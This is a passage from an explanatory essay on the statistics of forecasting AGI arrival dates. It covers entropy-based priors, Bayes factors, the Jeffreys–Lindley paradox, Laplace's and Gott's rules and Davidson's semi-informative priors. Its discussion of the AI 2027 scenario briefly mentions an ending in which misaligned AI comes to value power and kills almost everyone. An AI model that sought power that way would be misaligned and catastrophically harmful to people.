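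Listing the possibilities differently gives an even stranger result. A forecaster could ask, for each of the next 100 years, whether an attempt to build transformative AI in that year would succeed. There are $2^{100}$ possible lists of answers, and the most spread-out distribution, the one that maximizes entropy, gives each list the same probability. Half of the lists have "yes" for the first year, so the forecaster would give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within a year. That puts the median in the first year rather than in 2052.

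### What correcting a mistake does

Humbali's remaining premise is that people who might be wrong should be less confident. Whether this is good advice depends on what they might be wrong about.

A forecaster who finds an error in their evidence should return to their prior, which need not be the most spread-out distribution available. In the invented example at the start, a report that research had doubled its pace raised the chance of arrival before 2030 from 30% to 63%. If the report turns out to be false, the forecaster should go back to 30%. That moves the forecast later, but it lowers the entropy of the two-way split between "before 2030" and "otherwise" from 0.66 to 0.61 nats. If the false report had instead announced a slowdown, undoing the update would move the forecast earlier. Similarly, someone who thinks they have seen a dropped phone fall upwards becomes less sure of how objects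 fall, and becomes confident again on learning that it was a trick.

The forecaster may instead have misjudged how well each hypothesis predicts the evidence. If they know which way they usually err, they should correct for it. Yudkowsky, for example, moves his dates slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. If the forecaster doesn't know which way they err, the mere possibility of error gives them no reason to move their forecast in either direction.

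Forecasters may also have failed to think of the right hypothesis, which is probably the most common mistake in forecasting AI. This usually calls for a wider distribution, but whether to widen it towards earlier or later dates depends on what the missing possibilities have in common. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find methods that used computing power more efficiently, which would bring AGI earlier than the Open Philanthropy report implied. Someone who expects most surprises to be obstacles, such as a shortage of data or a war over chip factories, should widen the distribution towards later dates.

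Falling back on the most spread-out distribution can also make learning impossible. After 50 years of failure, the forecaster who gave every list of yearly answers the same probability still gives success next year a 50% chance, because half of the remaining lists have "yes" for that year. People can learn from a pattern only if their prior makes patterns more probable than noise, so many Bayesians favour priors that give more weight to simpler hypotheses. A person who discards a mistaken calculation and returns to a prior of this kind may well end up with a narrower forecast.

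Eli Lifland's record shows that even a sensible correction is hard to get right. The AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts gives a median for AGI of about 2060 in 2021, when he allowed for a tendency of people interested in AI safety to favour early dates. His reason was better than Humbali's, because it named a bias and its direction. In July 2022 he moved his median to about 2050, after he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. His median was 2038 by January 2024 and 2031 by April 2025, and it later moved back to 2035. Judged by his own later views, the correction had moved his 2021 forecast in the wrong direction.

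People can still have good reason to widen their forecasts. Many forecasters learn from experience that events fall outside their ranges too often. Suppose one of them starts with a flat distribution between 2 and 5 years from now, then moves 30% of her confidence to a log-flat distribution from 1 to 100 years. Her median moves only from 3.5 to 3.8 years, while her 90th percentile moves from 4.7 to about 22.

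### How the evidence treats two forecasts

Whether a narrow or a wide forecast does better depends on when transformative AI arrives. For example, hypothesis A spreads the probability of arrival evenly over the ten years from 2027 to 2036, and hypothesis B spreads it evenly over the hundred years from 2027 to 2126. Someone with no reason to prefer either hypothesis gives them equal odds.

The outsider should update by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

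| Evidence | Probability under A | Probability under B | Bayes factor | Outsider's new probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival in 2030 | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 for A | 91% |
| No arrival by the end of 2027 | 90% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 for B | 48% |
| No arrival by the end of 2031 | 50% | 95% | 1.9 to 1 for B | 34% |
| No arrival by the end of 2035 | 10% | 91% | 9.1 to 1 for B | 10% |
| No arrival by the end of 2036 | 0% | 90% | A refuted | 0% |

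Each year without transformative AI counts against A, slightly at first and more heavily as fewer of A's years remain. But arrival in any year up to 2036 still leaves A ahead by 10 to 1. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, for instance, B leads by 3.1 to 1. Arrival in 2034 then has a probability of 1/3 under A and 1/93 under B, which favours A by 31 to 1 and puts A ahead by 10 to 1 overall.

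The risk of refutation offsets A's large reward for early arrival. If B describes the world correctly, there is a 10% chance that arrival comes early enough to favour A by 10 to 1, and a 90% chance that A is refuted. The average Bayes factor for A is then $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$. Someone who believes B therefore can't expect A to gain from the evidence on average, and nobody can improve their prospects simply by claiming more precision than they have.

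A can be refuted mainly because it gives later dates no probability, and less because it is narrow. A cautious version of A could put 95% on 2027 to 2036 and leave 5% for later or never. Arrival in 2030 would still favour it over B by 9.5 to 1. If 2036 passed without transformative AI, the evidence would favour B by 18 to 1 but would not rule A out. A forecaster with a narrow range loses very little by keeping a small probability on later dates, and Amodei's phrase "almost certainly no later than 2030" leaves room for this.

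### The cost of a very diffuse hypothesis

B loses so heavily after an arrival in 2030 because it spent 99% of its probability on years in which nothing arrived. Statisticians call the resulting penalty an Occam factor. If a hypothesis $H$ has an adjustable quantity, such as the arrival year, then roughly

$$P(\text{data}\mid H) \approx P(\text{data}\mid \text{best setting}, H) \times \frac{\text{range of settings that fit the data}}{\text{range of settings that } H \text{ allowed}}.$$

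A and B can each fit an arrival in 2030 perfectly by setting the year to 2030, but this is only 1 of A's 10 settings and 1 of B's 100. The Occam factors are therefore 1/10 and 1/100, and their ratio is the Bayes factor of 10.

The penalty can be large enough to outweigh a better fit. Suppose one hypothesis fixes the yearly chance of transformative AI at 5%, and another treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Under the fixed hypothesis, the probability of ten years without success is $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. The flexible hypothesis includes the setting that fits best, a yearly chance of zero, but averaged over all its settings the probability of ten failures is only 1/11, or 9%. The evidence therefore favours the fixed hypothesis by 6.6 to 1. Its prediction was also riskier, since success in the first few years would have counted heavily against it.

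The 5% hypothesis would lose its advantage if failures continued for long enough. After 100 years without success, it would have given that outcome a probability of 0.6%, against 1.0% for the flexible hypothesis, which would then be ahead by 1.7 to 1. An Occam factor penalizes a hypothesis for the probability it assigned to outcomes that didn't occur. The flexible hypothesis still comes out ahead when the fixed hypothesis made the actual outcome very unlikely.

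Even a poor hypothesis can beat a rival that is diffuse enough. For example, a trend extrapolation might predict arrival in mid-2030, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of one year, while a diffuse hypothesis treats arrival as equally likely at any time in the next 100 years. Suppose transformative AI then arrives in mid-2033, three standard deviations later than the trend predicted. Under the trend hypothesis, an error at least that large in either direction has a probability of only 0.3%, so a conventional significance test would reject that hypothesis.

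A Bayes factor compares how much probability density each hypothesis put on the actual date. The trend hypothesis put 0.0044 per year on it and the 100-year hypothesis put 0.01, so the evidence favours the 100-year hypothesis by 2.3 to 1. If the vague hypothesis had covered 1,000 years instead of 100, its density would have been 0.001, and the evidence would favour the trend by 4.4 to 1. With 10,000 years, it would favour the trend by 44 to 1. Only the width of the vague hypothesis differs between the three cases.

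This is an example of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, named after Harold Jeffreys and the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. A significance test can firmly reject a precise hypothesis while a Bayes factor favours it because the rival hypothesis is so diffuse. An improper prior over all future years is the extreme case. It gives every particular date a density of zero, so any forecast that gives the actual date a positive density does better.

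People who choose a very wide prior to be cautious may therefore end up favouring the precise hypothesis they distrust. Widening an already wide prior often matters little within a single hypothesis once good data come in, but it can determine the result of a comparison between hypotheses. Anyone who reports a Bayes factor should therefore say how wide the vague hypothesis was and why.

The paradox doesn't make the trend prediction a good one. With a standard deviation of three years, the prediction would have had a density of 0.081 per year at mid-2033, beating the original version by about 18 to 1 and the 100-year hypothesis by about 8 to 1. This moderately precise prediction does best of the three, but making it would have required judging the size of the likely error correctly in advance.

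### Detailed scenarios

Added details can only lower a story's probability because of the conjunction rule, by which two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone:

$$P(X \text{ and } Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) \le P(X).$$

*AI 2027* is a good test because it is so detailed. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model, and research by AI then leads to superintelligence in about a year. In one ending, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. One detail is that the AI systems come to value power, and other things useful for almost any goal, for their own sake. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Lifland recalled that the team had given this perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

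People often misuse the rule to object to detailed forecasts. It compares a story with a shorter version of itself, not with other stories of the same length. A month-by-month account of what actually happens between 2025 and 2030 would have looked wildly improbable in 2025. A critic who shows that *AI 2027* was unlikely to come true in full has only shown what is true of every scenario. A stronger criticism would be that a different, equally detailed story was much more probable.

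Lifland said the team aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. Vaguer claims would have been more likely to be true, but he thought it valuable to work out the events and offer specific hypotheses that others could dispute. The AI Futures Project stressed its uncertainty about the date several times in the original scenario, and later added a paragraph about it to the foreword. According to Astral Codex Ten, one reason for keeping 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved was that changing it would be annoying.

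This reply fairly describes what the authors believed, but readers may still come away more confident than the authors were. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely the same break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although by the conjunction rule two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone. An invasion would give a reason for the break, and the forecasters seem to have judged how coherent the story was instead of how probable.

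*AI 2027* was meant to have some of this effect, since Lifland said that a scenario makes the subject feel more real than an abstract argument does. The team also worried about the effect, and Lifland said that one reason they wrote two endings was that a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were.

A scenario that gives the most likely event for each month paints a misleading picture of the whole period, as Lifland explained. Suppose that every month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing extraordinary happens, so a three-year story written this way contains no such events. But the chance of 36 quiet months in a row is $0.97^{36}$, or only 33%. The chance of exactly one extraordinary event is 37%, and the chance of two or more is 29%. The quiet story is still more likely than any other single story,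 because a story with one event in a particular month has a chance of only about 1%.

Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more extraordinary events, even though this would have given critics easier targets. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that the scenario will look too fast in hindsight because some unlikely event it left out will have caused a delay. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance of delaying AI development, the chance of at least one delay is about 65%, but a writer who considers the events one at a time would leave out all ten.

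MIRI's argument holds only if the omitted events are mostly delays. That is plausible for ordinary projects, in which many things can go wrong and few can go surprisingly well. It is less certain for AI research, where a new method can save years of work. Leaving out every unlikely event could make a scenario too slow as well as too fast. The scenario's date should therefore come from a distribution that includes such events, and its authors can then choose a story to illustrate one part of that distribution.

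### Does expert disagreement call for a broad forecast?

Ord's argument for spreading probability widely is better than Humbali's because it starts from evidence. In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among experts is a broad distribution over arrival dates.

One of his premises is that smart and informed people disagree too much for a narrow range to be reasonable. Someone who holds a narrow range must think it very unlikely that those who disagree see the matter more clearly, but among equals the other person does so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence and methods. His other premise is that many of the experts have broad distributions. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, has one. In a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80%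 interval was at least 50 years wide. The 2023 forecasts are out of date, since most forecasters have moved to earlier dates, but Kokotajlo's is from 2026.

Ord suggests that averaging the distributions of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. To see what averaging does, suppose that hypotheses A and B are now the forecasts of two experts, and that someone who trusts both equally gives each a weight of one half.

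| | Median wait | 10th to 90th percentile | Entropy in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5 years | 1 to 9 years | 2.30 nats |
| Expert B | 50 years | 10 to 90 years | 4.61 nats |
| Equal mixture | 9 years | 2 to 80 years | 3.98 nats |

The mixture's entropy is higher than 3.45, the average of the two experts' entropies. A mixture of distributions always has at least the average entropy of its components, whatever the base measure. In this respect Ord's argument is much stronger than Humbali's.

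But the argument favours a vaguer forecast only for some people. The mixture is far broader than A's forecast, so anyone who starts with A's view should broaden it and move their median later. It is somewhat narrower than B's, at least in years, so someone starting there should become more precise and move their median 41 years earlier. Disagreement is a reason to move towards the other experts, which means a later date only for people whose dates are earlier than the experts' overall.

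The result also depends heavily on the weights. With 80% on A and 20% on B, the forecast is broad, with a median of 6 years and a 90th percentile of 50 years. With 90% on A, it is narrow, with a median of 5.5 years and a 90th percentile just under 10. Ord's call for breadth therefore depends on his premise about equals, because a person entitled to put 90% on one expert can reject that call.

Some people may be entitled to such weights. Experts with better records deserve more trust, and Todd's comparison found large differences in how well groups had predicted recent progress. Yudkowsky would go further. He doesn't accept that the people who disagree with him are his equals, and he says he responds to their arguments, not to the mere fact that they disagree. Hardly anyone else can claim as much, and forecasters with good reasons to think they are better than others often have rivals who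 think the same of themselves. A reader with no forecasting record has even less basis for putting 90% on one expert.

The choice of experts creates another difficulty, the same one Humbali had. A sample from AI companies would give earlier dates than a sample from economics departments. Ord reduces the problem by including people from both ends of the debate, but he still has to decide who counts as an expert. Experts also influence one another. If several have read the same paper or moved towards one another's views, their forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. If each has already widened their distribution to allow for the others' views, mixing the distributions counts the disagreement twice.

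Ord's observation that the experts have broad distributions avoids most of these problems. Even someone who put all their weight on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 would have an 80% interval more than 20 years wide. The argument fails for someone who puts nearly all their weight on Amodei, but it supports a broad distribution for most other choices of expert.

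## Estimating the date from the failures so far

A forecaster who can't decide which experts to trust can start from the fact, which almost nobody disputes, that researchers have tried to build AGI for about seventy years without success. How much these failures should lower the chance of success in the next ten years depends on how hard the forecaster would have thought the task was before anyone tried.

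### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even after only three days. The same method gives AGI a 0% chance of arriving tomorrow, and would keep giving 0% until the day it arrived.

Laplace instead treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For AGI, write $p$ for the chance that a given year of research succeeds, and start from a prior that is flat between 0 and 1. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so after $n$ failures Bayes' rule gives $p$ a density of $(n+1)(1-p)^n$. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average value of $p$:

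$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

You get the same answer by adding one success and one failure to the record before the first trial, then calculating the simple success rate. Forecasters call these a virtual success and a virtual failure.

The chance of $m$ more failures is the product of the chances of failing each time, and most of the terms cancel:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}\times\frac{n+2}{n+3}\times\dots\times\frac{n+m}{n+m+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

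Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) applied this rule to AGI, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. That gave 64 yearly failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was $1 - 65/81$, or 20%. If 2026 also ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures with ten years left, and the chance falls to $10/81$, or 12%.

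Davidson did this calculation mainly to show what is wrong with it. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth, with no failures yet, should have put the chance of AGI at 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year would have started much lower. Davidson argues that this early optimism carries over into the forecast for 2036, because only the record of failure lowers the rule's estimate for the next year.

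The answer also depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year a better unit than a month. The chance of AGI in the first year is 50% with yearly trials but 12/13, or 92%, with monthly ones. The chance within ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

However, the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast for 2036. Monthly trials give 20.0% and yearly trials give 19.8%. The only difference is whether the virtual failure lasts a month or a year, and both are short next to 64 years of real failures. For anyone forecasting today, the rule's high starting probability is a more serious fault.

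Laplace's rule also gives no weight to the possibility that AGI never arrives, because the chance of $m$ more failures falls to zero as $m$ grows. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a correction that Haldane proposed in 1932, which gives "never" its own share of the prior. Suppose a forecaster gives "never" a 50% chance and Laplace's rule the other 50%. The probability of 64 straight failures is 1/65 under Laplace's rule and 1 under "never", so the Bayes factor is 65 to 1 in favour of "never". The forecaster ends up 98.5% sure that AGI will never arrive, with a 0.3% chance of seeing it by 2036. Few people would accept that conclusion from 64 years of failure. The flat prior leads to it by making early success so likely that its absence counts as overwhelming evidence for a rival hypothesis such as "never".

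### Removing the choice of trial length

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem of trial length with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and estimates a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and estimates 11/21, or 52%. They have the same data, so their disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

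Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to stop dividing time into trials:

1. Suppose that successes arrive at a constant but unknown rate $\lambda$ per year. The chance of no success in $T$ years is then $e^{-\lambda T}$.
2. Choose a prior for $\lambda$ that has the same form whether time is in months or years. Its density must be proportional to $1/\lambda$, for the same reason that a change of units led to the log-flat prior.
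3. Update on $S$ successes in $T$ years. Their likelihood is proportional to $\lambda^S e^{-\lambda T}$, so the posterior density is proportional to $\lambda^{S-1}e^{-\lambda T}$.
4. Average the chance of no success in the next $t$ years, $e^{-\lambda t}$, over this posterior. The result is

$$P(\text{no success in the next } t \text{ years}) = \left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-S}.$$

For AGI, $S$ is zero, so the formula gives a 100% chance of no success over any future period. It fails for the same reason as Haldane's prior. With only failures, the posterior density, $e^{-\lambda T}/\lambda$, has infinite area near $\lambda = 0$.

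Adding one virtual success multiplies the posterior by $\lambda$, which cancels the $1/\lambda$ and leaves $e^{-\lambda T}$. This has a finite area, so the average exists:

$$P(\text{no success in the next } t \text{ years}) = \frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (T+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

Sevilla and Erdil derive the same result in two other ways. If a forecaster applies Laplace's rule with shorter and shorter trials, the answer approaches $T/(T+t)$. The seismologists' answers of 67% and 52%, for example, are approaching 50%. The formula also follows from a restricted form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. In this restricted form, each program prints some number $k$ of zeros (failures) and then switches to ones. The shortest convenient codes give each program a weight of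 about $1/k^2$, and after a long run of zeros, the chance that at least as many more will follow is one half.

These routes all assume that success comes eventually. Sevilla and Erdil also acknowledge that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so they warn against using the rule when the record is still short and there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Adding the virtual success amounts to replacing the $1/\lambda$ prior with a flat prior over the rate. This solves the problem of trial length, but it also introduces a substantial assumption about how hard the task is likely to be.

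### Gott's formula and the Lindy effect

The chance of success within $t$ years, after $T$ years without it, is now

$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T+t}.$$

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an equivalent formula in 1993, which he derived without using rates. Suppose the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the total period before some event. The share of the period that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If $T$ years have passed so far, the event comes within the next $t$ years when that share is at least $T/(T+t)$, which has a probability of $t/(T+t)$.

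Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for another third of its age to three times its age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The same reasoning, applied to AGI at the end of 2026 after 70 years of waiting, gives a median further wait of 70 years and a 50% interval from 23 to 210 years.

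The two arguments agree because, as Sevilla and Erdil note, adding a virtual success has the same effect as assuming that the observer was equally likely to have looked at any moment.

The physicist Carlton Caves has criticized Gott's formula in several papers. His central objection is that people nearly always know something about how long things of the relevant kind last. A visitor who meets a woman at a random moment in her life can consider her equally likely to be in any part of it. But once the visitor learns that she is 90, Gott's formula implies an even chance that she will reach 180. Caves offered to bet Gott that particular elderly dogs wouldn't live to twice their current ages. He concluded that the formula suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

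Bayes' rule shows that Gott's formula depends on the prior for the total wait, $D$, as well as on the assumption that the observer arrives at a random moment in it. Under that assumption, the likelihood of finding that exactly $T$ years have passed is $1/D$, provided that $D$ is longer than $T$. Multiplying this by a log-flat prior, which is also proportional to $1/D$, gives a posterior proportional to $1/D^2$, and Gott's formula follows. Any other prior for $D$ gives a different formula.

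That assumption is also doubtful for AGI. Far more people forecast its arrival now than in 1980, largely because AI systems have improved. If interest tends to peak shortly before success, we are probably late in the wait and Gott's formula overestimates the remaining time. If interest follows booms that come to nothing, the formula could underestimate it.

Part of Gott's conclusion holds even without the assumption that we are observing at a random moment. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last longer still. In a 2023 paper, Toby Ord showed that this effect can appear even if nothing becomes more durable with age. Each item can have a constant hazard rate, as long as the observer doesn't know what that rate is.

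Suppose half of a large set of research problems each have a 10% chance of being solved each year, and the other half each have a 1% chance. A problem picked at random has a 5.5% chance of being solved in the first year. After twenty years, researchers have solved most of the easy problems, and 87% of those that remain are hard ones. A problem picked at random from those remaining then has a 2.2% chance of being solved in the next year, though no individual problem has become harder. Ord showed that this average chance can fall over time even if each problem's own chance rises.

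A long record of failure to build AGI is therefore a reason to expect a longer wait, all else equal, if the forecaster is unsure how hard the problem is. But this doesn't support the claim that the expected further wait equals the time already spent. Davidson gives the example of a month-old building. It would be silly to expect it to stand for only one more month, because most buildings last for decades. He thinks the claim becomes roughly correct only when something has lasted much longer than anyone first expected.

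### The semi-informative prior

Davidson's replacement for Laplace's rule keeps the trials and changes the prior. He uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of densities between 0 and 1:

$$f(p) \propto p^{\,v-1}(1-p)^{\,b-1}.$$

Here $v$ is the number of virtual successes and $b$ is the number of virtual failures. Laplace's flat prior has $v = b = 1$, and the Jeffreys prior has $v = b = \tfrac12$. Each real failure adds one to $b$, so the posterior is another beta distribution.

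The first-trial probability is the share of virtual observations that are successes, $v/(v+b)$. If this is $1/N$, then the chance of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{v}{v+b+n} = \frac{1}{N+n/v}.$$

The formula separates the forecaster's initial view of the difficulty, $N$, from the effect of the failures, $n/v$. The forecaster also has to choose a starting date and a definition of a trial, which together determine $n$. Davidson calls the result semi-informative because he sets $N$, $v$, the starting date and the definition of a trial using common sense and rough historical analogies, without looking at what AI systems can do.

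The number of virtual successes controls how quickly the forecaster's estimated chance of success falls as failures accumulate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The chance for the next year drops to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with 1, and only to 1/105 with 10. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is too large, since fifty failures aren't surprising when each year had a 1% chance of success, and the drop to 1/105 is too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1 because it makes the numbers easy to interpret. With 1 virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/N$, there is a 50% chance of success within the first $N-1$ trials.

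Before the first trial, the probability that success comes on exactly trial $n$ is

$$P(n) = \frac{B(v+1,\; b+n-1)}{B(v,\,b)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. This is the beta-geometric distribution, which with 1 virtual success simplifies to

$$P(n) = \frac{b}{(b+n-1)(b+n)}.$$

Davidson's central first-trial probability for calendar years is 1/300, a figure he reached by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals. With 1 virtual success, $b$ is 299. At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the following year was $1/(300+64)$, or 0.27%. The chance by the end of 2036 was

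$$\frac{16}{299+64+16} = \frac{16}{379} = 4.2\%.$$

At the end of 2026, the forecaster will have seen six more failures and will have six fewer years left. The denominator stays the same, so the chance becomes $10/379$, or 2.6%. Almost all of the drop comes from the shorter period, since the chance would have been 2.7% even if the forecaster had learned nothing from the six extra failures.

With 1 virtual success, every method so far is a version of Gott's formula with some extra years of failure added before 1956:

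$$P(\text{arrival within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{T_0+T+t}.$$

Gott's own formula adds none, so $T_0$ is zero. Laplace's rule adds one trial, and Davidson's central prior adds 299 years. The table compares the results, assuming a start in 1956 and no AGI before the forecast date.

| Method | Extra failure before 1956 | Chance in the first year | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | Median further wait from the end of 2026 |
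|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gott, or time-invariant rule | none | 100% | 20% | 12.5% | 70 years |
| Laplace, monthly trials | 1 month | 92% | 20% | 12.5% | 70 years |
| Laplace, yearly trials | 1 year | 50% | 20% | 12.3% | 71 years |
| Semi-informative, 1/300 | 299 years | 0.3% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 369 years |

The 100% in the first row looks absurd. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the period ahead is much longer than the record, and at the start of research there is no record at all. The last row avoids this problem, but its median arrival date is near the end of the twenty-fourth century. That date may seem incredible, but very little information went into it.

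The semi-informative prior also removes the problem with trial length, provided the forecaster sets the first-trial probability based on a fixed period. Suppose they think AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years of research. The first-trial probability is then 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2161 for monthly ones. Both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020.

It also gives more sensible results when AGI might be impossible. If a forecaster in 1956 assigns 20% to impossibility and 80% to the 1/300 prior, the 64 failures raise the chance of impossibility only to 23%. Allowing for impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. The failures are weak evidence of impossibility because they were already likely under a prior with a low first-trial probability.

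For the same reason, past failure is a poor argument for dismissing AGI. In 1956, the 1/300 prior gave a 5.1% chance of success in the next 16 years. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next 16 years was 4.2%. Someone who puts that chance below 1% has to defend a very low first-trial probability or point to evidence that this method leaves out.

### Davidson's overall estimates

The 4.2% comes from treating each calendar year as one trial. Davidson also defined trials by the growth in research effort and by the growth in computing power used to train AI systems, and both definitions gave higher chances. His central estimate started with a 30% weight on each of the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible.

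He then updated those weights on the failures. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, 64 failures are 61% likely under the first and 94% likely under the second, so the weights become 39% and 61%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.4%, compared with 5.2% if the weights had stayed equal.

Davidson estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%. He regarded both ends of that range as fairly extreme, because the low end combined several pessimistic choices and the high end several optimistic ones. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives his central estimate as about 11% before 2050 and 20% before 2100. It also mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is about the chance of AGI by 2036 that results from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A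 first-trial probability of 4% would have given a 15% chance by 2036.

These figures date from 2021, and even then Davidson didn't offer them as his full opinion. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who received only annual reports on the inputs to AI research and the news that nobody had built AGI yet. That person would know nothing about language models. Davidson said the results for the next few years were probably too high, because the AI systems of the time were clearly far from AGI. When he assumed that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%.

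That year has now passed, but 4.6% isn't a good forecast for someone who has followed the news. AI systems have improved enormously since 2021, yet the method counts each year of improvement as another failure, the same as a year without progress. Its output makes sense only as a prior, to be updated on the evidence the method leaves out.

### Does each attempt have the same chance?

Laplace's rule, the time-invariant rule and the semi-informative prior all assume that every trial has the same chance of success, even if nobody knows what it is. This is a strange assumption to make about invention. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, when computers were feeble and most of the necessary ideas didn't exist, but researchers in 2020 could build on 64 years of work. The early failures are therefore weak evidence of how difficult the later attempts were.

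Davidson accepts that the assumption is false. He first suggests starting the count later, for example in 1966 if success was impossible in the first ten years. With the 1/300 prior, that only raises the chance of success by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits this isn't fully satisfactory, because the real chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero.

His better reply is a model in which AGI arrives once researchers have completed several separate achievements, each with its own beta prior. If there are two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance that both succeed in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 in the original model. But the chance of completing each one within a century is about 50%, so the chance of completing both is about 25%, the same as in the original model.

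From the end of 2020, this version gives the following chance of AGI by 2036:

$$\frac{(80/179)^2-(64/163)^2}{1-(64/163)^2} = 5.4\%.$$

The two squares are the chances, as of 1956, that researchers complete both achievements within 80 years and within 64 years. With 100 required achievements and the same 25% chance over the first century, Davidson gets 6.9%.

Making early success less likely therefore raised the forecast for 2036. The total probability for the first century is fixed at 25%, so any probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s must be added to later decades. Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per year. With ten steps, the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises above the original model's after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of two of it.

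This answers the objection only if the century's total should stay fixed. If a forecaster discovers that AGI needs two achievements and keeps a first-trial probability of 1/300 for each, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops to 1.4%. Davidson says he already allowed for AGI having many parts when he chose 1/300. A critic who thinks he allowed too little should lower the total, but would then be disputing the first-trial probability, not the assumption of a constant chance.

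Davidson gives a more general defence in Appendix 12 of his report. A forecaster can treat the beta-geometric distribution as a direct statement of how much effort AGI might take, ignoring the trials that produced it. The choice of distribution then matters only if another reasonable one would give a very different answer. Davidson argues that the important features are the curve's initial height, how it changes at first and how quickly its tail falls, and that his inputs can adjust all three well enough. He expects other distributions to change the probability of AGI by 2036 by less than a factor of two if the forecaster keeps the same views about difficulty, past failures and future effort.

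In one test, Davidson compares the 1/300 prior with two alternatives that decline more slowly. If failures never lower the yearly chance, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 5.2%. If every year has the same probability as seen from 1956, it is 5.3%. The differences are larger with a first-trial probability of 1/100, where the beta prior gives 8.9% and the alternatives give 15% and 16%. Davidson calls his case for the framework's generality inconclusive and lists about a dozen families of distributions he hadn't tried.

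The defence works for the isolated forecaster he has in mind. In 1956, nobody had reason to single out 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely years for AGI to arrive, so any reasonable curve would be fairly smooth over that period. The defence is weaker for someone who knows how the research has gone. If each calendar year is a trial, a beta prior can only make the hazard rate fall as failures accumulate. But the hazard rate in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast rises before it falls, which no choice of first-trial probability or virtual successes can reproduce.

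Knowing how much work remains can also matter far more than the shape of the curve. Davidson's models with several achievements use only the fact that at least one is still missing. If the forecaster instead knows that exactly three are missing, that researchers have attempted each of them since 1956, and that Laplace's rule applies to each separately, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is $(16/81)^3$, or 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing. The result is the same whether there were originally three achievements or a thousand, because the model assumes that success at one gives no information about the others. That assumption is hard to believe for AI, where a single method has often brought progress on many tasks.

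## How the starting date and the reference class change the answer

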